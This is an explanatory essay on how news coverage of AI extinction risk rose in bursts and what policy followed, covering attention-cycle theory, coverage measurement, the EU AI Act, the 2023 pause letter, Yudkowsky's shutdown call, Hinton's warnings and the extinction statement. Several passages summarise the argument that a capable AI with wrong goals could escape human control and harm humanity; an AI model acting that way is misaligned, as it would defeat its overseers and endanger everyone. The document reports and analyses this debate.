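# Media Attention to AI Extinction Risk and Its Effect on Policy

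## Attention cycles, policy windows and how coverage is measured

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. People who take it seriously usually argue that several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, but nobody has a dependable method for giving such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. They argue that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could pursue them at humanity's expense, and people might not be able to stop it. "Existential risk" also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, though journalists often use the two terms interchangeably.

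Advocates press governments or companies to act on extinction risk. They include computer scientists, philosophers, some heads of AI companies, and non-profit groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Critics think the scenario is too speculative to guide policy, or worry that focusing on it distracts from harm that AI already does.

News coverage of this dispute has come in bursts, and advocates have tended to treat each burst as a chance to win new laws. It is unclear whether this works, because attention might fade too quickly or governments might have acted anyway. Political scientists have debated both possibilities since the 1970s, mostly over issues like pollution, health care and transport, and their ideas apply to AI with some adjustments.

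### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), wanted to know why Americans had so suddenly become interested in the environment when the environment itself had changed much less. Downs's answer was that public interest in domestic problems moves through a cycle of its own, in five stages of varying length:

1. The pre-problem stage. Some bad condition exists and may already alarm experts or interest groups, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought that conditions are usually worse at this point than later, when people have noticed them.
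2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public notice. With the alarm comes confidence that society can fix the problem fairly soon and without much rearrangement, partly because voters press politicians to say so.
3. Realising the cost. People gradually see that a solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions. Cars cause traffic jams and smog, but people keep buying them because they like getting around.
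4. Decline. Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others are simply bored. By then another issue has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery and competes for the same attention.
5. The post-problem stage. The issue passes into what Downs called a "twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs expected an issue that has been through the cycle to keep a higher average level of attention than one the public has never discovered. The agencies that governments create during the period of enthusiasm also tend to outlive it. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created as part of its War on Poverty, was still operating after poverty had faded as a central issue. So a government body founded at the height of an alarm might still matter long after coverage has declined.

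According to Downs, problems that go through the cycle generally have three traits: most people do not suffer from them, the arrangements behind them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves, or have stopped being so. Extinction risk has the first trait in an extreme form, since nobody has suffered from it yet. It also has the second, because the systems that worry advocates are products that companies sell and people find useful. It is doubtful whether it has the third, because the end of humanity is a dramatic subject but there is nothing to film. The riots held attention for as long as television showed them every night, while a warning provides only a day or so of footage of someone speaking.

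The comparison calls for some care because Downs assumed that attention swings while the underlying problem stays roughly the same. AI has changed a great deal between bursts of coverage, so a new burst may partly be a response to real change. Downs's critics add that the model neglects how attention to one issue can increase or reduce attention to another, which seems relevant for a subject that shares headlines with job losses and chatbots.

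### Kingdon's policy window

Even when attention is high, a government needs something to enact and a reason to enact it. The political scientist John Kingdon came to this view by studying how health care and transport proposals reached US federal policymakers, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, divides policymaking into three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years. The politics stream includes the public mood and changes of government. A policy window is a period when someone can join the three streams, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that it is often fleeting.

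Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand. Most windows, they add, close before anyone exploits them. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* reprints a passage in which Kingdon's successful policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". For extinction risk, a week of frightening headlines therefore supplies at most one of the three things required. If advocates begin drafting a bill when the headlines appear, they will probably finish it during Downs's stage of decline.

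Kingdon also doubted that the press opens many policy windows. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, quote his conclusion from interviews with Washington insiders: "The media report what is going on in government, by and large". Researchers have since tested this view by experiment. Whether or not Kingdon was right in general, it is hard to tell in any case of AI coverage whether the press prompted government action or followed it. When a prime minister announces a summit on AI, newspapers write about AI, and a chart of articles will show coverage and government action rising together without showing which came first.

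### Media storms

In 2014, Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave gave the phrase "media storm" its current meaning, a sudden and sustained surge in news coverage of one item. Hardy's doctoral thesis at the University of Antwerp, *Media Storms* (2016), sets out four criteria: coverage must rise explosively, take up a substantial share of all the news, last, and appear in several outlets at once. Hardy preferred the term to "media hype" because "hype" presupposes that journalists are exaggerating, which has to be checked case by case. The same caution seems right for AI, where "hype" is a common accusation.

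Hardy then set numerical thresholds for the definition, using the front page of the Flemish newspaper *De Standaard* and the main newscasts of two broadcasters, VRT and VTM, from 2001 to 2008. The number of storms counted depended heavily on how much coverage had to grow from one week to the next and what share of the news it had to fill.

| Outlet | 150% growth, 15% share | 150% growth, 20% share | 150% growth, 25% share | 200% growth, 25% share |
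|---|---|---|---|---|
| *De Standaard* | 109 | 48 | 33 | 32 |
| VRT | 74 | 35 | 24 | 21 |
| VTM | 102 | 36 | 20 | 18 |

The same newspaper had either 109 storms in eight years or 32, depending on the thresholds. The count also depends on how much of the news is sampled. At 150 per cent growth and a 20 per cent share, VTM's total rose from 36 to 248 when Hardy looked only at the first seven items of each newscast. Hardy settled on requiring a quarter of the front page but only a fifth of a newscast, partly because this produced similar numbers of storms in each outlet. That choice is reasonable, but any claim that AI had "a media storm" in a given month depends on a similar one.

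These criteria are hard to meet. Hardy's storms lasted around two weeks on average and included the 2004 tsunami and the bankruptcy of the Belgian national airline. Government, crime, war and disasters dominated storm coverage, and science and technology ranked near the bottom in all three outlets. A burst of stories about extinction risk can therefore be very large for the subject and still fall well short of a storm. "Peak" is the safer word for a short period in which coverage or searches are far above their baseline, which is either the ordinary level before the burst or the level to which attention settles afterwards.

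*Catching Fire in the News*, a 2026 book by Boydstun and three co-authors (introduced in UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*), examines why one event sets off a storm and a similar one does not. It compares 43 storms with 43 similar events that never became storms. The storms combined a newsworthy event, an existing public conversation that it fitted into, free space in the news, and amplification by politicians, celebrities or activists. Free space is largely a matter of luck, since a war or an election in the same week can fill it. *From Showers to Hurricanes*, a study of two decades of US news, sorts storms by shape into "Dominant Plateaus", "Explosive Outbursts" and "Slow Boils". A half-life, the time it takes attention above the baseline to fall by half, describes an outburst well but a slow boil rather badly.

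### Measuring attention

Counting news articles, the oldest method, measures what editors chose to publish rather than what people read. A database such as Nexis may count one agency story many times if many local papers printed it, and it normally gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a passing mention. The results also depend heavily on the search terms. Searching for "existential risk" misses articles that use only the word "extinction", and catches articles about climate change that mention AI once. Broad topic categories have a similar problem. Hardy's procedure sometimes flagged a media storm when there was no single dominant story, because two unrelated events, such as a car crash in Spain and a gas explosion in Belgium, fell into the same category in the same week.

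Search indices, of which Google Trends is the best known, come closer to measuring what the public wants to know. Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches in a given place and period, scaled so that the highest point equals 100, rather than the number of searches. Choosing a different period or adding a more popular term to the chart can therefore change a term's scores, even when the number of searches for it is the same.

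Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) shows how easy it is to misread search data. It reports that searches for "rainforests" had fallen to about 18 per cent of their 2004 level, and searches for "pollution" to 43 per cent. The blog post treats this as a fall in the number of searches, but the figures measure the share of all searches. People make far more searches now than in 2004, so the number about rainforests probably fell by less. The data also understate the decline because they begin in 2004, after the 1990s enthusiasm had passed, and so leave out the peak. Searches rise every year when school starts, so some may be for homework rather than out of concern for the environment.

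Wikipedia publishes daily page views for each article. These are actual counts, which makes them easier to compare over time. But they don't measure how many people are interested in a topic, because one person can generate several views, automated programs generate some, and people who get their answer from a search page or a chatbot generate none. Interest in a topic can also be spread across several articles, such as one about the risk and one about the person who has just warned of it.

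View counts on social media posts are the easiest figures to quote and probably the least informative. X, formerly Twitter, counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls past or has already seen it, so the count overstates how many people read the post. The platform's ranking system decides how widely a post travels, and both mockery and agreement can raise the count. X has displayed these counts only since December 2022, so there is no comparable baseline from before OpenAI released ChatGPT the previous month.

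A measure of attention is most reliable when compared with its own past values. It is meaningful to report that articles rose tenfold above their baseline, but a tenfold rise in articles alongside a threefold rise in searches usually doesn't show that the press cared more than the public.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

The best available evidence on early coverage is a Nexis search reported in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a post on a University of Nottingham blog. Brigitte Nerlich searched English-language news for articles that combined "existential risk" with AI and found over 2,000 since 2005, with a clear upturn from about 2017. The search ran until 8 June 2023, so the total includes the first half-year of ChatGPT, when coverage surged. Even if all the articles had appeared before ChatGPT's release, the average would have been about two a week across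 the English-language press, so the actual average before ChatGPT must have been lower.

Nerlich looked more closely at the roughly 200 articles that came from British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The centre listed AI as one of four threats, and some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. This is an early example of the science-fiction frame. A frame is the angle from which a story presents an issue.

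The warnings that followed came from famous people and usually needed a news event to draw coverage. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the entrepreneur Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, but the *Sunday Times* reported it together with Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. Article counts cannot separate the two topics when one story covers both.

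This looks like Downs's pre-problem stage, since some experts were alarmed but most of the public was paying little attention. The alarm had consequences, though perhaps not ones that advocates would choose now. In December 2015 the *Financial Times* reported that Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others, worried about where AI was heading, had announced OpenAI, a $1 billion non-profit project to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

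Musk was still calling AI a "fundamental existential risk" in 2017, and in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord rated the danger from AI above that from climate change in his book *The Precipice*. Rees, who had also brought the subject into the newspapers, was less alarmed. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, he told the *Sunday Telegraph* that human stupidity was more likely to hurt us than artificial intelligence.

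## The launch of ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests in fluent prose, on 30 November 2022. Earlier bursts of coverage about extinction risk had mostly depended on a famous person saying something alarming. This time a product that anyone could try prompted the coverage, and journalists wrote mainly about what it could do, who would profit from it and whether pupils would use it to cheat. Coverage of AI rose immediately, but extinction seems to have become a major subject only with the open letters of spring 2023.

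### The rise in AI coverage

The most detailed before-and-after comparison comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They used Google to search 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall (eight American, five British and five Indian) for the six months on either side of the launch. After they removed duplicates and articles that did not discuss AI in the main text, 5,846 articles remained. The monthly average rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold. These averages don't support the tenfold rise given in the paper's abstract. Google may favour recent articles, so the true rise could be somewhat smaller.

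Some of these outlets had barely covered AI before. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the sample dated from the first six months, and coverage on the Indian sites grew roughly tenfold. Articles also mentioned AI more often, an average of 11.8 times compared with 8.8, which suggests AI was more often the main subject.

Later rises in coverage also followed events in the industry and in government. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorted 24,827 English-language articles about generative AI (systems that produce text or images) by topic. Articles on companies' technology peaked in the two weeks from 12 February 2023, just after Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine Bing. Articles on regulation and security peaked in the week of 7 May, after the White House met the heads of large technology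 companies. The study matched peaks to events only by date, but the May peak fits Kingdon's view of the press because it followed a government meeting.

### More warnings, many of them vague

Ryazanov and colleagues also used semantic frames to study how the content had changed. A semantic frame is a standard type of situation with slots for the people and things involved, unlike the news frames described earlier. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", "warning" belongs to a frame called Warning, in which the artists fill the slot for the speaker and the images fill the slot for the topic. A computer program labelled the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers compared how common each frame was before and after the launch.

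The table shows six of the 19 frames they classed as related to danger, with rates per 10,000 labelled frames calculated from their counts.

| Semantic frame | Before launch | After launch | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 | Yes |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 | Yes |
| Being at risk | 22.5 | 31.1 | Yes |
| Catastrophe | 13.3 | 11.9 | No |
| Killing | 9.2 | 11.6 | No |
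| Destroying | 5.1 | 5.7 | No |

Warnings tripled as a share of the total, although from a very low base, and talk of risk nearly doubled on one measure. The frames closest to extinction hardly changed. They are crude proxies for coverage of extinction, because a story about a military drone can contain the Killing frame, but a wave of articles about the end of humanity would probably have made at least one of them more common.

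The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Part of this rise may be mechanical, since an article that mentions AI more often has more chances to contain such a frame. Multiplying the shares by the average number of articles per month gives about 50 articles with a danger frame a month before the launch and about 377 after it. Most of that increase came from the higher volume of coverage rather than the change in tone.

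Two of the researchers then read 400 sentences containing danger frames, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 per cent. In the remaining sentences AI was neutral or helped against some other danger. Much of the growth came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. These sentences referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining them.

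A reader who saw the phrase "the dangers of AI" could have thought of job losses, scams or human extinction. This vagueness might have made journalists and readers more willing to listen when scientists warned specifically of extinction a few months later, but nobody has tested this.

Mentions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are a better clue to coverage of extinction risk, because most arguments for that risk concern AGI or something beyond it. The term usually means a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. About 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned AGI both before and after the launch, but the number of those articles rose from 15 to 100. People would therefore have come across the idea far more often, but only because there was so much more news about AI.

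The main weakness of the comparison is that it runs to 31 May 2023, so the second half of the sample includes the pause letter of March and the first day or two after the extinction statement. Because the paper pools all six months, some of the extra warnings must come from the letter and the statement rather than from ChatGPT. The inclusion of the pause letter makes it more striking that AGI's share did not rise.

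Coverage was also less gloomy overall than the danger frames suggest. Xian and colleagues ran their articles through a program that classifies tone and found 66 per cent neutral and 28 per cent positive, which leaves about 6 per cent negative. These figures probably make the coverage look too positive, because two press-release services, PR Newswire and Business Wire, supplied about an eighth of the articles, and the program had been trained on tweets. Still, a reader in early 2023 could easily have seen more warnings about AI than ever before while most AI news was neutral or positive.

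### Extinction beside other harms

Two studies by the same team show how much room extinction took up once the coverage had settled into a routine. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out the articles that reported negative effects of AI, summarised each effect and assigned it to a category. This left 16,312 articles. Because an article can report several harms, the categories overlap:

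| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category includes loss of control over AI that leads to war, as well as extinction. The 7.2 per cent is a share of the articles that reported harm. As a share of all 42,853 articles about AI in the sample, the figure is just under 3 per cent.

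The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper, mistakenly define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, which is the definition of a different category. GPT-4o seems to have applied the label as intended anyway. On a sample of 1,060 summaries that two of the researchers had categorised by hand, it found 95 per cent of those they had marked as existential, and three-quarters of the summaries it put in that category belonged there. If those rates held across the full set, the true share would be nearer 6 per cent than 7.

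The differences between regions are modest. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 per cent of European articles about harm and 6.7 per cent of North American ones, and African outlets gave it the least space. Outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-biased mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles on harm, against 6.8 per cent for left-biased outlets. In Oceania the right-biased figure reached 23.1 per cent, but it is based on very few articles and probably means little.

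A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used 12,385 articles on AI harms from six countries. It also used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which is drawn from academic, government and industry lists of risks. The repository puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that also includes chatbots that are merely unreliable.

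| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 18.4% |

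The last column covers more than extinction, as the American articles show. In that category, right-biased outlets tended to write about AI that could cause mass harm or wipe out humankind, while left-biased outlets tended to write about systems that lacked judgement and had guardrails that were easy to break. The wording was not noticeably partisan, unlike in the coverage of misuse, where right-biased outlets complained of governments making AI "woke". The two studies draw on the same news database for the same period, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both also average over almost three years, which would largely hide a short peak in extinction coverage.

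Two academics writing for The Conversation, a website where scholars write for general readers, searched *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* from 1980 to 2023 for "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After excluding articles centred on religion and entertainment, they found 9,380 that also mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was practically absent from these articles until 2015, but in 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than nuclear war.

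Climate change and disease had each passed nuclear war by the 1990s, so it was no longer a very high bar. The total also works out to a little over 200 articles a year across three large newspapers. The count gives a column mocking the "AI apocalypse" the same weight as a scientist's warning, and the 2023 figure covers the whole year, including the open letters. Still, the count shows that the three papers had come to associate AI with the end of the world, whether or not they took the idea seriously.

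### General-purpose AI in the EU's draft law

The clearest political effect of the launch was in Brussels, where the European Union was already working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by use, so a program that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. This approach was hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, which thousands of different products can build on, because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

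People had noticed the AI Act's gap on general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others raised it in a public consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, suggested treating such systems separately, and France took up the idea in 2022. By late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, the governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose AI should have some obligations. Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute and so has a reason to stress its foresight, but the dates of the Council's work support the account. Parliament had also been debating the matter since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which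 monitors lobbying.

ChatGPT made the question urgent. In early March, Volpicelli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that lawmakers were going "back to the drawing board". By then Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members steering the bill through Parliament, had proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

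Parliament's version of the AI Act set separate duties for foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of data. Two committees backed the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament followed in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Developers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks, meet design, information and environmental requirements, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative systems like ChatGPT would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, design the model not to generate illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. This was Parliament's negotiating position, and the final rules depended on talks with EU governments, which ran until December.

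Extinction risk had little visible part in this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release on the committee vote, the duties were meant to protect fundamental rights, health and safety, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Benifei's statement after the vote was about citizens' trust, legal certainty and innovation, and Tudorache's was about Europe leading the way on trustworthy AI. The copyright and disclosure rules would do little to protect against a system that escaped human control.

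The pause letter reached these lawmakers after they had started on the new rules. In April 2023 twelve members of Parliament responded with a letter that rejected its "more alarmist statements" but accepted its "core message" that powerful AI called for political action, according to The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI*. Tudorache told reporters that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" of the need for serious political attention, according to Fox News. In the members' letter, Tudorache, Benifei, Voss and others (2023) asked AI laboratories to "maintain control over the evolution" of what they were building. This request to companies, which was not part of the bill, was the closest the lawmakers came to the advocates' central worry.

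Advocates concerned about extinction probably had more influence through the 2021 consultation than through the 2023 headlines. The Future of Life Institute had identified the gap more than a year before ChatGPT launched, much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. The governments' earlier agreement suggests that the Act would have included some duties for general-purpose AI anyway. The launch seems to have changed how detailed and demanding Parliament wanted those duties to be.

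## The pause letter and the extinction statement, spring 2023

In spring 2023, four warnings within ten weeks made extinction a major theme in coverage of AI. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thought a pause was far too little, called for a worldwide shutdown. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, then left Google to speak more freely about its dangers. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

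By early November the United States had an executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted an international summit and opened a safety institute. Most of the government work had begun before the warnings, so they do not explain all of it. They most plausibly led to new action in Britain.

### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies could not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would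 audit.

The letter's proposed pause was narrower than the phrase "pause AI" suggests. Only a few companies could train the models it covered, and existing products could stay on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. The institute also asked governments for measures that did not depend on a pause, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material and public money for safety research.

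The institute gave several reasons for a pause. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and whether people should automate away all jobs, develop minds that might outnumber and replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The first footnote lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, although Bender and Gebru are among the best-known critics of extinction warnings. The letter thus covered the concerns of people worried about disinformation as well as those worried about superintelligence.

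The best-known signers were Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Researchers gave more weight to others, such as Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signers saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

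Reported signature counts vary widely. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. The institute counted 27,565 by 5 May, while a paper written later that month put the total at over 50,000, perhaps because it included names the institute had not yet checked. Checking was a problem at the start. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, so journalists also reported on whether the list was genuine.

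*Fortune*'s article opened with Musk and Wozniak, much as earlier coverage of extinction risk had relied on famous names. The institute described the coverage as intense and thought it had added to the momentum for regulation. It gave two examples from the same week: the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US consumer protection regulator to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, called on governments to put an ethical framework for AI into practice. Neither is strong evidence of influence. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter. UNESCO used the letter to press its member states on ethics principles they had adopted in 2021, so the letter probably helped it get attention for an existing request.

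### Why people signed the letter

Newspapers often treated the signatures as a count of people who feared that AI would destroy humanity. To test this, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 early signers for *Why They're Worried*. They started with the first hundred whose addresses were public and added nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors.

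Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

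They signed anyway because they wanted somebody to slow down or pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the market.

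They worried mostly about more immediate problems, including misinformation, people becoming attached to chatbots, fraud, job losses, weapons, and the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the exceptions. He argued that nobody should build a system with even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and that developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe.

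Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and signers with reservations may have been more willing to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. MIT is also over-represented. The study therefore can't establish what share of all signers feared extinction. It does show that some people signed without that fear, even among the early signers whose expertise gave the letter much of its credibility.

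A government that responded to the letter with rules on disinformation or privacy would have given many of these signers what they wanted without doing anything about extinction risk.

### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

On 29 March, the day the pause letter made the news, TIME published an article by Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in California. He had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for about twenty years, and had refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

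Yudkowsky started from the usual argument that nobody can reliably give a smarter-than-human system the right goals, and thought a laboratory might build one without noticing. He argued that engineers can usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure with such a system would kill everyone, so the method has to work the first time. He noted that it had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023 and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. On that estimate, a six-month pause would make little difference.

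He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and lower the legal limit on computing power for training as methods became more efficient. They would also have to enforce the ban on countries outside it, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

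The airstrike line drew much of the attention. Some readers took it as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied this in notes he added over the next two days, explaining that he meant a conventional strike on a data centre, even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He conceded that it would be extraordinary to enforce a treaty against countries that had not signed it, and said he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

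Both documents came up at a White House briefing a day later. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter's signers wanted. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed the challenges the letter raised in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022, and that a wider federal process was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The room laughed, Jean-Pierre complimented Doocy's delivery, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* reported the exchange as comedy.

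The blueprint did come out before ChatGPT, so the press secretary was right that the government was already working on AI, though any press secretary has an obvious reason to say so. The blueprint was a set of voluntary principles about matters such as civil rights and safety, and had little to do with Yudkowsky's scenario. The administration could present the pause letter as support for work it was already doing, but it had no prepared answer to a warning about extinction.

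### Hinton's departure from Google

On 1 May *The New York Times* published an interview with Hinton, 75, who said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had no campaign behind him and no document for others to sign. He had joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, and was nicknamed "the Godfather of AI" for his work on neural networks, the mathematical models behind systems like ChatGPT.

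The Associated Press article *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) noted that many famous people were already warning about AI, including Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Warnings from inside the field were attracting particular attention. Hinton's also involved some personal sacrifice, since he was giving up a job and saying that he regretted part of his life's work. He was not protesting against Google, which he said had behaved responsibly.

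Hinton had not signed the pause letter, but he wanted something fairly close to it. According to Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, he thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. In March he had told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less.

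As with the pause letter, coverage of Hinton's departure emphasized different dangers. Prakash's headline was about "bad actors", and the article dealt first with fake images and text, then with jobs. Nerlich found that on 2 May *The Independent* presented it as a warning about existential risk from robots. Both accounts were fair, because Hinton was worried about all of these dangers, but a reader of Prakash's article would have come away thinking mainly about fraud.

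### Twenty-two words

Four weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, removed the ambiguity with a one-sentence statement dated 30 May. In 22 words, the center argued that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, along with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war.

The signers were the main news. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three companies most associated with advanced AI, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Chinese professors also signed, as did scientists who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. None of Meta's leaders did. The center confirmed each name by email or personal contact, which avoided the pause letter's problem with false signatures.

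Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told reporters that the statement was short partly because the signers disagreed about what a catastrophe would look like and how to prevent it, and some would not have signed a longer text. He also told *The New York Times* that the center had not wanted to push a menu of 30 possible interventions because "it dilutes the message", as quoted in *Q&A* (2023), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s newsletter.

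The other reason for choosing "extinction" was precision. Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that "existential risk" would have been a Rorschach test, meaning different things to different people. Readers could not take "extinction" to mean an economic crash, though many signers also worried about other dangers.

The center also wanted to make the subject easier to raise. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement is meant to overcome this. An online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope of bringing the topic into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express publicly without seeming extreme.

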